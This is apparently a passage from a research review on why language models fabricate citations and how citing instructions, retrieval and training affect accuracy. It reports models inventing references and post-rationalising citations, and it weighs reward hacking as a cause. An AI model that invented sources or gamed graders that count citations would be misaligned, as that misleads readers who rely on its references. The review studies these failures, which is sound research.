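The fall doesn't hold for every base model, either. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, whose fabrication rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when he asked for citations. He doesn't know why. The increase in post-trained models is the more reliable result, because with all fifteen checkpoints their average still rose from 35.2% to 74.9%, while the base models' average barely changed (11.9% to 10.1%).

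Answer length explains only part of the increase in fabrication. With slightly different weighting, post-trained models fabricated in 73.8% of answers when asked for citations and 45.5% when asked for a long answer, a difference of 28.4 percentage points. In the analysis Naboulsi originally registered, the difference was 12.6 points.

The two figures differ in how the references were checked. Software first looked up each reference in scholarly and legal databases, and a language-model judge with web search then re-examined those the software had not confirmed. The registered plan was to accept every reference the software confirmed. But when Naboulsi checked 20 of those by hand, he found that 8 were fabricated. He therefore had the judge re-examine 6,852 more of them, wherever a new verdict could change an answer's score, and reported the results with and without this correction. The correction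 made the most difference to answers to the citation request, which contained the most references. Both sets of results support an effect of the request beyond that of length, but the estimated size of that effect differs considerably between them.

The raw rates for each kind of question, with base and post-trained models combined, show where the increase occurred.

| Question about | Neutral | Citations expected | Length-matched | Abstention permitted |
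|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known work | 16.2% | 44.9% | 13.8% | 11.4% |
| An obscure work | 29.4% | 50.9% | 30.3% | 8.2% |
| A nonexistent work | 55.0% | 60.8% | 68.1% | 13.9% |

The increase was largest for well-known works, where one might expect the request to do the least harm. This may be partly because the request was for at least two citations. A model that can cite the famous paper still has to produce a second reference, which may be invented. For nonexistent works, asking for a long answer led to more fabrication than asking for citations.

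Permitting abstention reduced fabrication for every kind of question, largely because fewer answers contained a reference (31.9%, compared with 67.7% under the neutral prompt). The abstention prompt did not also ask for sources, so the experiment doesn't show whether "give me references, but only if you are sure they exist" would work as well.

### Reward hacking or following instructions

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of quality while doing worse at what it is meant to measure. Invented references would be an example if graders rewarded answers that look well sourced without checking the references.

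Naboulsi tested whether a simple grader would favour such answers. He trained a small preference model on four surface features of Tülu 3's answers: the number of citations, whether the format was correct, and whether the author names and the journals looked plausible. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. On pairs of OLMo 2 answers, it preferred the post-trained model's answer to the base model's 85.8% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 51.6%, and almost all of those comparisons were ties. The preference model therefore rewarded the number of citations, with little sign that it favoured more scholarly-looking ones. People also tend to prefer answers with more citations, so a grader of this kind is plausible, but Naboulsi built this one for the experiment and did not examine the graders that developers used.

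His main prediction about training failed. He expected later stages to increase fabrication most on questions about obscure works, where a real source exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final releases, but it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works. Across twelve checkpoints, the factor by which each training stage increased the odds of fabrication was only 1.09 times larger for obscure works than for well-known ones, and the 95% confidence interval (0.98 to 1.21) included no difference. The experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had predicted. With fifteen checkpoints, that chance was 83% and the ratio was 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction. These results are modest evidence against the targeted form of reward hacking he predicted, though rewards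 could still have produced a general habit of inventing references.

A simpler explanation is that the model is following instructions. Post-training teaches a model to do what users ask, and a model that complies with a request for two references will invent them if it can't remember any. The length-matched prompt separates the effect of requesting citations from the effect of requesting length, so it can't distinguish compliance from reward-seeking.

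Two other results fit this explanation. Most of the increase in fabrication appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and preference optimisation added less. Post-trained models also responded to being told that uncertainty was acceptable, although the size of the effect varied considerably between checkpoints. Much of the effect of asking for citations came from the models giving more of them. In the fifteen-checkpoint analysis, the odds ratio comparing how post-trained and base models responded to the request (1 would mean no difference) fell from 6.75 to 2.28 after adjustment for the number of citations.

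The two explanations are compatible, since developers reward compliance and may also reward visible sources. Naboulsi answers the question in his title with "possibly, but not proven". Settling it would require changing the reward during training, for example by training one copy of a model with a grader that checks references and another with a grader that only counts them.

Naboulsi also trained a simple classifier to tell real references from invented ones using the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). On references from questions it had not seen, the classifier scored an AUROC of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance on the same task. Developers might be able to use activations to flag doubtful references, but this result does not show that the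 model knows it is making them up.

The direction of the study's results is more reliable than the exact percentages. Naboulsi was the only person who labelled the references in the hand-checked samples. In the larger sample, the checking process caught 78% of the references he considered fabricated, and he agreed with 78% of its fabrication labels. Partway through the run, the judge also became more likely to label references as fabricated, for reasons he could not establish. Most of his tests found no sign that this shift affected some prompts more than others, but one suggested a different effect on the abstention prompt. The study is also limited to models with between 8 and 72 billion parameters and includes no closed frontier models.

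### Adding a date window

People who ask for references often have further requirements, such as recent papers only. Zhao and colleagues tested how these requirements affect the references by putting 144 academic questions to four models, which produced 17,443 citations. All five of their prompts asked for references, so the study measures the effect of adding requirements, not the effect of asking for references.

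The table gives the share of each model's references that the software confirmed as existing.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five references | 0.381 | 0.235 | 0.090 | 0.068 |
| Five references from a set period | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| Eight references for a survey of approaches | 0.475 | 0.203 | 0.020 | 0.038 |
| Five references, with no claim of access to training documents | 0.349 | 0.175 | 0.078 | 0.045 |
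| All the constraints together, eight references | 0.106 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

Asking for references within a date window reduced Claude Sonnet's share of confirmed references from 0.381 to 0.119. The models could meet the date requirement by writing a suitable year, and at most 2.6% of any model's references fell outside the window, so checking only the dates would not reveal the problem.

The windows all ended in 2025 and typically covered five years. Recent papers have had less time to appear in bibliographies, and some may have come out after a model's training data ended. Naser similarly found that all ten of his models had fabrication rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher when he asked for "recent and influential" references than when he asked for "seminal and foundational" ones.

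Asking for more references did not always lower the confirmed share. Claude Sonnet's share rose to 0.475 when it had to give eight references for a survey covering several approaches. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it had enough real references to draw on. Qwen and Llama, which had far fewer, did worse on the survey than on the basic prompt.

### Why models recall famous works better

A famous article appears in many bibliographies, blogs, course pages and forums, so a model has more chances to learn its details than those of an obscure article.

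*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. Among the real papers, GPT-4.1 reproduced the bibliographic records of more frequently cited ones more closely (r = 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). Niimi estimates that accurate recall starts to become the norm at around 90 citations and that records become nearly word-perfect at around 1,250. These thresholds come from one model, one field and a small sample, so they are rough guides at best.

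GPT-4.1 also got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than it did co-authors and journals. Niimi suggests this is because writers often mention a paper's title or first author in running text, while the full list of authors, the journal and the page numbers rarely appear outside a bibliography. Among the partly wrong references, whether the year was right had almost no relation to how famous the paper was. Niimi thinks the model guesses a year in which the topic was popular.

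Maxim Topaz and colleagues found a different pattern in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. Among references with a real title and an identifier that led to the right paper, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%. The author list was correct only 51.7% of the time, usually because the model gave the right first author and invented the others. References with a working identifier are probably the ones that models have memorized best, which may explain why the journals and years were correct so much more often than in Niimi's sample. Both studies suggest that models learn the first author before the co-authors.

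A model can get a reference wrong even for a very famous paper if other papers have similar titles. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers have written surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 combined them into "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", supposedly by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2023.

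The rate of fabrication also depends on how familiar the subject is. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* had GPT-4o write literature reviews on three psychiatric conditions. According to Naser's summary, GPT-4o fabricated 6% of references on major depression but 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders.

Naser also found that when at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. Models can independently reproduce the citation for a famous paper, but they are unlikely to fabricate the same fake one. However, filtering references this way favours well-known works, so a researcher looking for neglected ones would lose many of them.

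### "According to" prompting

A user can ask a model to rely on a source without asking for a reference list. In *According to*, Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023) added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions, without giving the models any documents. Such a prompt asks the model to draw on a body of text that it probably saw during pretraining, and doesn't require it to reconstruct the authors, year and page numbers of a particular work.

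To measure whether this worked, they calculated how much of the answer appeared word for word in the named source:

QUIP = (25-character strings in the answer that also occur in the source) / (all 25-character strings in the answer)

Twenty-five characters is about five words. A score of 0.5 means that half of the strings occur in a source such as Wikipedia. Exact matching misses paraphrases, so the score underestimates how much the model draws on the source.

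The best prompt told ChatGPT to use only information attributable to Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the overlap with Wikipedia from 32.8% to 37.0% and accuracy from 32.9% to 33.9%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.6%. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, gained more accuracy, improving by 5% to 21% in relative terms on three sets of short-answer questions. On tax cases, telling ChatGPT to draw on the US tax code raised the overlap with the code from 4.4% to 13.3% and accuracy from 52% to 55%.

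Prompts that pushed for direct quotes did worse. One that had ChatGPT continue from "Here's a direct quote" reduced accuracy to 27.6% on Natural Questions and 70.1% on TriviaQA, while hardly changing the overlap on Natural Questions. So a gentle instruction to rely on a familiar source may help a little, but asking for exact wording from memory can make the answer less accurate. The models are old, and the results may not carry over to current ones.

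Quoting also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. When asked to complete Smokey Bear's slogan, the model GPT-J answered "Only you can remember" instead of "Only you can prevent forest fires". The Wikipedia instruction made its explanation overlap more with Wikipedia, but the explanation was about human memory.

Weller and colleagues found two patterns that match the results on references. Models quoted more accurately when the people and things in a question often appeared together in the training text. Of two versions of the same model, only the one trained to follow instructions quoted noticeably more when asked. That training seems to make a model more responsive to any mention of sources, which can help when the model has memorized the source well but leads it to make things up when it hasn't.

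Later work used training to encourage quotation. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) sampled several answers to each prompt, ranked them by their overlap with a chosen body of text, and trained the model to prefer those with more overlap. It compared only answers of similar length, so that the model could not simply learn to write longer or shorter ones.

### Results for newer models

Topaz and colleagues tested models without web search. Their study covers models released up to May 2026, but not the flagship models released since. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, replaced one reference in each with a placeholder, and asked each model to supply the missing reference. They deliberately made the test hard by including 50 passages in which the original reference was fabricated.

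Ministral 3B, a small model, fabricated references 98.4% of the time, while GPT-5.5 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of its responses and got every checked detail right in 48.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct references, at 54.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers almost as often as Opus 4.6, but its list of authors was right in only 28.7% of those references, compared with 78.7% for Opus.

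Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest overall fabrication rate, at 10.2%, largely because it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, 21.3% of its references were fabricated, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never declined. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the passages.

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* reports a lower fabrication rate for the default public version of ChatGPT. In answers to questions based on orthopaedic guidelines, ChatGPT fabricated 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%), but fewer than half of all the references were correct in every detail. These results aren't directly comparable with the others because ChatGPT may have been able to browse the web.

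Access to a bibliographic database can prevent many of the errors if the model doesn't have to copy out the record. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 vague descriptions of computer science papers, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". With web search alone, it produced a perfect reference 28.2% of the time. It sometimes replaced unfamiliar names with more common ones, turning Ma'mon Abu Hammad into Manal Abu Hammad. Searching DBLP, a database of computer science publications, raised the figure to 47.1%, but the model often left out details when it wrote the entry itself. When the model only selected a record and software copied it from DBLP, the figure rose to 82.7%. Most of the remaining errors were real records of the wrong paper, because a description as vague as "Chaki ieee25" can fit more than one.

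## Citing documents the model has retrieved

An assistant that can search has documents to read and, usually, an instruction to cite them. When its answers are better than those of a closed-book model, most of the improvement may come from the documents rather than the citations. Researchers measure the effect of the documents by comparing the same model with and without them, but to measure the effect of citing, they have to keep the model and the documents the same and change only the instruction.

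### What the documents add

Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes OpenScholar, which researchers built to review scientific literature with citations that readers can verify. The system searches 45 million open-access papers and checks its own output to improve accuracy. In the preprint, *OpenScholar* (2024), 16 scientists compared AI answers with 108 expert answers. GPT-4o without retrieval beat the experts only 31% of the time, because it covered too little of the literature. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary (2026), OpenScholar's answers were more useful than the experts' about 50% to 70% of the time, and it scored 6.1% higher than GPT-4o on correctness.

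It is hard to tell how much of this came from the documents. OpenScholar also checks its own work, and one version uses a specially trained model. OpenScholar led PaperQA2, another tool that searches the literature, by almost as much (5.5%), so access to papers is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The length of the answers may also have influenced the scientists. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that answers from two versions of OpenScholar averaged 1,447 and 706 words, compared with 424 for the experts' answers.

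*MedCite* (2025) makes a cleaner comparison on medical questions, because the same search tool attached the citations whether or not the model had read any documents. Without documents, the model answered 71.4% of the questions correctly. Retrieval raised accuracy but lowered both citation recall and citation precision. When the model was given the ideal documents, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but citation recall was still only 57.5% and citation precision 43.2%.

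Documents help most when the model doesn't already know the answer. *Connectomics Informed by Large Language Models* (2025) asked models which brain regions are connected. On a brain map with many newly defined regions, background documents raised accuracy from 72% to 80% when the prompt had the model reason step by step. With a minimal prompt, the documents led the model to report so many false connections that accuracy fell. On another map, GPT-4 Turbo reached 80.5% when it had to find and cite papers, slightly below its best result from memory, but the citations gave researchers something to check.

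### Changing only the instruction to cite

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, measured the effect of citing directly. They gave seven models 1,000 questions about long documents. Each model answered every question twice, once normally and once with a citation to particular sentences after each statement. GPT-4o then graded the answers against reference answers, after software had removed the citations so that they could not influence the grade. The correctness ratio compares the two scores:

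CR = C / C_LQA × 100%

where C is the score with citations and C_LQA is the score for ordinary long-document question answering. A ratio below 100% means that citing made the answers worse.

| Model | Score without citations | Score with citations | Correctness ratio | Ratio on report summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 78.3 | 77.6 | 99% | 98% |
| Mistral Large | 76.4 | 73.6 | 96% | 88% |
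| GLM-4 | 77.2 | 73.7 | 95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.5 | 62.0 | 95% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 69.4 | 88% | 75% |
| GLM-4-9B | 70.8 | 62.3 | 88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.2 | 52.1 | 86% | 80% |

(The overall ratio is an average of the ratios for five groups of questions, so it can differ slightly from the ratio of the two average scores.)

Every model did worse on average when it had to cite, but the size of the loss depended on the task. GPT-4o's score fell 3% to 8% on questions with fairly specific answers, 25% on summaries of government reports, and 20% on real users' requests about very long documents. Claude 3 Sonnet improved, from 75.3 to 81.3, on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Having to find a sentence to cite for each step may have helped, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

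Besides telling the models to cite, Zhang and colleagues numbered every sentence in the document so that it could be cited, required the models to mark where each statement began and ended, and showed them one example of the format. They attribute the losses to the difference between this task and the models' post-training data. If they are right, much of the loss came from the unfamiliar format, and models with more practice at citing should lose less.

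### A newer comparison, and a misleading score

Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, also compared answers with and without citations. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Their framework, FullCite, requires a model to follow each claim with the name of a document and a word-for-word passage from it. They tried three ways of getting the models to comply:

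- **Prompting:** the instructions ask for citations, and nothing enforces them.
- **Constrained output:** software tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document name or a quotation, and blocks any token that would break the format or depart from the document's wording.
- **Repair:** the model writes its answer with citations, and software then replaces any slightly inaccurate quotation with the closest passage in the cited document.

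Yeginbergen and colleagues call the repair method "posthoc", but the model chooses its documents before the repair step runs. In one example, the model misquoted "responsible" as "responsive". Constrained output would have rejected the quotation at that word. The repair step found the right passage because the quotation and the passage shared well over 70% of their words.

For yes/no questions, the study reports macro-F1, which averages a system's scores on questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no".

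| Method | Biomedical questions: score | Biomedical questions: citation rate | Questions from 32 fields: score | Questions from 32 fields: citation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No citations requested | 38.6 | – | 49.0 | – |
| Prompting | 81.8 | 35.6% | 60.7 | 52.5% |
| Repair | 69.5 | 91.5% | 48.4 | 74.9% |
| Constrained output | 63.9 | 90.4% | 38.5 | 73.4% |

Prompting scored best on both sets, largely because the models often ignored the request to cite and immediately answered "yes" or "no". Yeginbergen and colleagues therefore treat the high score as a sign that the models failed to cite, not that they performed well. That is reasonable if the goal is an answer that readers can check. But the score measures correctness, so the table also suggests that enforcing citations made the models wrong more often.

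The enforcement method may have caused some of those errors. When the model broke the format, the software made it start again at a higher temperature, which makes its word choice more random. After three failed retries, the system replied that it could not answer from the documents. With constrained output, it gave this reply to 5.0% of all biomedical questions, 17.6% of those from the 32 fields, and 56.6% of those in ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions.

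The scores without citations also call for caution, because they may understate the models' accuracy. On biomedical questions, the models scored 38.6 without citations. A system that answered "yes" to everything would get a macro-F1 of about 39 if 63% of the correct answers were "yes". The two scores are so close that the prompt or the scoring may have put the uncited models at a disadvantage, so it would be unwise to conclude that asking for citations doubled their accuracy.

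On biomedical questions with short factual answers, the score rose from 36.7 without citations to 42.2 with prompting and 52.6 with repair. Here the score measures how much of the wording matches a reference answer, so a model can raise it by staying close to the documents' phrasing. Some of the increase may reflect better answers, but we can't tell how much from this score.

The models were better at choosing a document than at finding the right passage in it. On ASQA, repair raised Qwen's score for finding the right passage from 12.8 to 61.9. The models also cited documents near the top of the list more often. With five documents available for each biomedical question, 81.8% of prompted citations were to the first two. The order of search results can therefore affect which evidence readers see.

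### Citing while writing or afterwards

Adding citations after the answer avoids the loss that Zhang and colleagues measured, because the text stays the same. They compared the approaches using GLM-4:

| Approach | Citation F1 | Correctness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole document and cite sentences while writing | 65.4 | 95% |
| Read only retrieved sentences and cite them while writing | 79.1 | 79% |
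| Answer from the whole document, then search it for sentences to cite | 57.3 | 100% |
| Answer from the whole document, then retrieve passages and pick sentences from them | 65.8 | 100% |

The approach with the highest citation F1 gave the worst answers. It retrieved about 40 sentences for each question, which made it easy to find one to cite but left out much of the document. On report summaries, the correctness score fell from 65.9 to 29.0.

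A model can draft an answer from retrieved documents and add the citations afterward. *MPR-CiteG* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model reads ten retrieved documents and drafts a complete answer. A second pass splits the draft into sentences, looks for a document that supports each one, and attaches a numbered link. General remarks can go without a citation. Lee and colleagues argue that this helps readers, who can be suspicious of any factual claim that has no number. But the second pass does not correct the draft, so an error stays in the answer whether or not the system finds a source for it.

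Some systems do revise the answer. Citation-Enhanced Generation (CEG) looks for support for each sentence and rewrites the answer until every sentence is supported. This could remove errors, but it could also remove correct statements whose source the search missed. In *C2-Cite*, Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested CEG on the three question sets in the ALCE benchmark, using Llama 3 8B. Compared with prompting the model to cite, CEG raised correctness slightly on explanatory questions, from 9.2 to 10.7, but lowered it from 38.6 to 31.0 on ambiguous factual questions and from 18.6 to 4.2 on questions that ask for a list.

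Saxena and colleagues compared citing while writing with post-hoc citation on four datasets. They tested eight methods, four for each approach, and ran all but one on Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives their main figures for each dataset. Coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the answer. Citation correctness combines citation precision and recall, so it scores the citations rather than the answer.

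| Dataset | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, post-hoc | Citation correctness, while writing | Citation correctness, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 97% | 99% | 27% | 26% |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Saxena and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off in which post-hoc citation finds more of the right sources and citing while writing is more precise, but only the FEVER results clearly show this. Post-hoc citation did better on both measures on ALCE, and the two approaches were about equal on REASONS. The FEVER figures are hard to reconcile with the definitions, because coverage is defined almost the same way as recall, and a recall of 27% would limit the combined score to 43% even with perfect precision. The two measures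 must therefore rest on different calculations, so comparing 27% with 94% requires caution.

Retrieval made a larger difference than the timing of the citations. When the model cited while writing, giving it retrieved evidence raised citation correctness on FEVER from 27% to 77% and coverage on LongBench-Cite from 11% to 58%. Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation for high-stakes uses and citing while writing for strict checks of individual claims. But CEG, their most advanced post-hoc method, also rewrites answers.

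### Training models to cite

If unfamiliarity causes much of the loss, training should reduce it. Zhang and colleagues had GLM-4 write questions and answers about long documents and then add citations to the answers. They trained two open models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, on the resulting 44,600 examples. To isolate the effect of the citations, they also trained a second copy of each model on the same questions and answers without citations.

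Models trained on cited answers scored higher than copies trained without citations. The smaller model scored 71.7 rather than 67.6, and the larger one 70.4 rather than 65.6. The largest gain was on report summaries, where the 9-billion-parameter model scored 59.6 rather than 46.4. When Zhang and colleagues compared answers by hand, they found that the citation-trained model made up less and drew on the whole document, while the copy trained without citations relied more on the beginning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the numbers in its citations help the model track which parts it has already covered.

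Zhang and colleagues measured these gains against copies they trained themselves. The developer's own chat version of the 9-billion-parameter model scored 70.8 without citations, about the same as the citation-trained model scored with citations. For that model, the training removed the drop in answer quality from citing, but the answers were no better than those of the best available uncited version.

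Yu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gave less accurate answers after training on cited examples than after training on the same kind of data without citations. They suggest that a marker such as "[2]" means little to a model that learned it as a generic symbol in pretraining, and that producing these markers distracts the model from the content. Their method, C2-Cite, replaces the model's internal representation of the marker with an average of the representations of the words in document 2, so that the marker carries some information about the document's content.

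The best version of the C2-Cite training method scored 24.3 for average correctness on the ALCE benchmark. Ordinary training on the same cited data scored 22.1, the same as prompting the untrained model to cite. On questions that ask for a list of answers, C2-Cite scored 13.8, below the 18.6 from prompting. Front, an earlier training method in the same comparison, raised average citation F1 from 35.3 with prompting to 50.3, but lowered average correctness from 22.1 to 20.7.

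The two studies' results may differ because of the documents they used. Zhang and colleagues used texts thousands of words long, where keeping track of sources can stop a model from neglecting half of the material. Yu and colleagues gave the model a few short passages, which are easy to keep track of without citations. Neither group tested this explanation.

### Where citations go wrong in multi-agent systems

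Hirsch and colleagues traced most of the faulty sentences in reports by AI-Q, Nvidia's deep research system, to the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. But the researcher agent, which turns search results into notes, made mistakes more often, in 70.8% of the sentences they sampled compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. Passages copied from a single web page were wrong or misleading 3.8% of the time.

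The tracing method helps explain the difference. It starts from the finished report and works backwards, stopping at the first agent that made a mistake. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's mistake. Many of the researcher's faulty sentences also never appear in the report, but some do and can look well sourced. In one kind of case, a search agent invented a claim, and the researcher and the orchestrator both passed it on faithfully.

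The kind of error depended on the system. In MS-Agent, 99% of the orchestrator's errors involved citations, and some reports cited the system's internal notes instead of the original web pages. TrajectoryKit runs a small model at every stage, and 95% of the errors in its reports were invented content. Typically, its orchestrator made up a precise statistic and cited a source for it. Because the three systems have similar designs, Hirsch and colleagues think the strength of the model matters more than how the agents are arranged. They did not test this by running the same system with different models.

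They then added one sentence to the instructions for AI-Q's orchestrator: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." On 50 research questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% and citation precision from 87.6% to 91.0%. An overall rating of report quality stayed at 52.6. The orchestrator's share of the errors fell from 84.7% to 77.0%, while the researcher's rose from 14.8% to 23.0%.

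This change is easy to make and recall improved by 5.1 points, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages suggest. The standard errors of the two recall figures are 3.9 and 3.2 points, so if the two sets of reports were independent, the improvement would be about as large as its own standard error and could easily be due to chance. Both sets answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might give a clearer result. Hirsch and colleagues did not check whether the reports became more accurate.

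Replacing the researcher's notes with passages from the original pages worked about as well as adding the sentence. Recall rose to 69.7% and precision to 94.1%. The passages gave the orchestrator better evidence, whereas the added sentence was only an instruction to be stricter with existing evidence.

### Quoting and synthesis

Quoting sources can also make an assistant's answers easier to verify. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) studied what readers gain and lose from this. For each of 480 questions, GPT-4 built an answer mostly from word-for-word quotations. It then rewrote that answer as a close paraphrase, as a shorter synthesis that drew conclusions from the quotations, and as a freer version that could add information. The study also tested answers that GPT-4 wrote from memory, to which a Google tool later added citations. Thirty-one crowd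 workers rated the answers and checked the citations.

One question asked whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, came from the same country. The quoted answer consisted of four sentences about the films and their directors, so the reader had to work out the answer. The answer in the synthesis was no, because one director was Argentine and the other British. A question about how often people with diabetes should check their blood sugar produced nine quotations, some about how to use the testing device. The synthesis covered the main points in four sentences.

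Raters found the syntheses more useful, but they took longer to check. Even a close paraphrase took over 40% longer to verify than a quotation, because the reader had to decide whether the new wording meant the same thing. Answers GPT-4 wrote from memory took up to three times as long, and their citations fully supported only 43.4% of the sentences. Worledge and colleagues report that perceived usefulness rose by as much as 200% from plain excerpts to the freest answers. Since the scale ran only from one to three, this probably means the rating roughly doubled or better, not that it tripled.

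When GPT-4 built its answers from quotations, at least 95% of citations supported some part of their sentence, even in the version that allowed freer synthesis. This may be because the model chose its evidence before writing the final text. The freer version was less fully supported because it could add claims that were not in the quotations.

Usefulness here means how well an answer appeared to address the question. The raters often lacked the knowledge to tell whether an answer was right, so the study does not show whether quoting or synthesis is more accurate. A quotation preserves the source's wording but can leave out an important qualification from the next sentence. A synthesis can answer a question that no single source answers, but adds a reasoning step that may be wrong. Worledge and colleagues recommend quotations for high-stakes work where people need to check the sources, such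 as finding legal documents, and freer answers where checking matters less.

### When the instruction changes accuracy

An instruction to cite is most likely to help when the documents contain the answer and the model might otherwise overlook it. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) looked at the statements that a good medical answer had to include. When GPT-4o retrieved the evidence for such a statement and cited it, it included the statement 66.8% of the time, up from 63.7% without retrieval. When it retrieved the evidence but did not cite it, the figure fell from 63.2% to 58.8%. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. These results fit the idea that citing makes a model use its documents, but they are weak evidence for it. A model that leaves out a statement would not usually cite the evidence for it, so the omission may explain the missing citation.

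The same study shows how citing could reduce accuracy. When the search missed the necessary evidence, Llama included only 39.4% of the required statements, compared with 46.7% when it answered from memory. A rule against uncited information would probably make this worse, because the model would have to omit even well-established facts that the search had not returned. Such a rule may still be right for medical or legal products, where unsupported answers are risky. Citing could also reduce accuracy in summaries and other tasks that draw on a whole document, particularly if the model has had little training in the required format.

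If the content of the answer is already determined, an instruction to cite retrieved documents may change only the answer's form. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) points out that the model can then cite a suitable passage it did not rely on. Adding citations after the answer is written also has no effect on accuracy unless the system removes or corrects the claims for which it finds no support.

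Even instructions that have nothing to do with sources can affect citations. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added a set of general rules to the prompts of two small models. With one of them, Qwen 2.5 7B, the number of answers that met the requirements for citations and content fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. Thirty cases on one small model can't show how common such failures are, but the result is a reason to test each prompt. To find out whether an instruction to cite improves accuracy, a developer can run the same questions and documents with and without it, remove the citations, and grade the remaining text, as Zhang and colleagues did.

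## Whether the cited source shaped the answer

A cited document can support an answer without having influenced it. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the assistant answers "Berlin" and cites a retrieved document that begins "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The reader cannot tell from the response whether the assistant took the answer from the document or produced it from training and then picked a document that agreed.

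In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it. They call a citation post-rationalised if the model answers from memory and then finds a document to fit. Post-rationalisation can happen even when the model writes the sentence and its citation together, unlike post-hoc citation, which is a design choice.

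A post-rationalised citation does not show how the model reached its answer. A model looking for a source that agrees with its answer may also cite a poor one if it has nothing better. In the Berlin example, a model that matches words could also cite a second document that mentions only the city's nightlife. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a more dangerous case, in which a model correctly gives a standard dose of 100 mg but cites a document that gives 10 mg.

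### Where the 57% figure comes from

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. After the model answered, they took a short phrase from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document, and asked again. The phrase alone adds no evidence, so if the model now cites the altered document, it is probably matching words.

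When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) if the document was random. The rate was 55% if the model had already cited the document for something else, and 57% if the document was relevant but the model had not cited it.

The 57% is therefore how often a trap worked under the conditions that suited it best, not the share of ordinary citations that are post-rationalised. The abstract's phrase "up to 57% of the citations" makes it easy to mistake one for the other. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) repeats the figure as a finding about retrieval systems in general and credits it to Dassen and colleagues, who ran a different experiment.

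The test also can't show where the answer came from. Command R+ may have drawn it from the right passage and relied on word matching only to select the citation. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the pasted phrase would not change how the model produced its answer.

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, by Mehedi Khan and Md. Shariful Islam Bhuyan, repeats the test with a control:

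attributable rate = P(model cites the document | phrase added) − P(model cites the document | no phrase added)

In one case, the model Qwen2.5-7B named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

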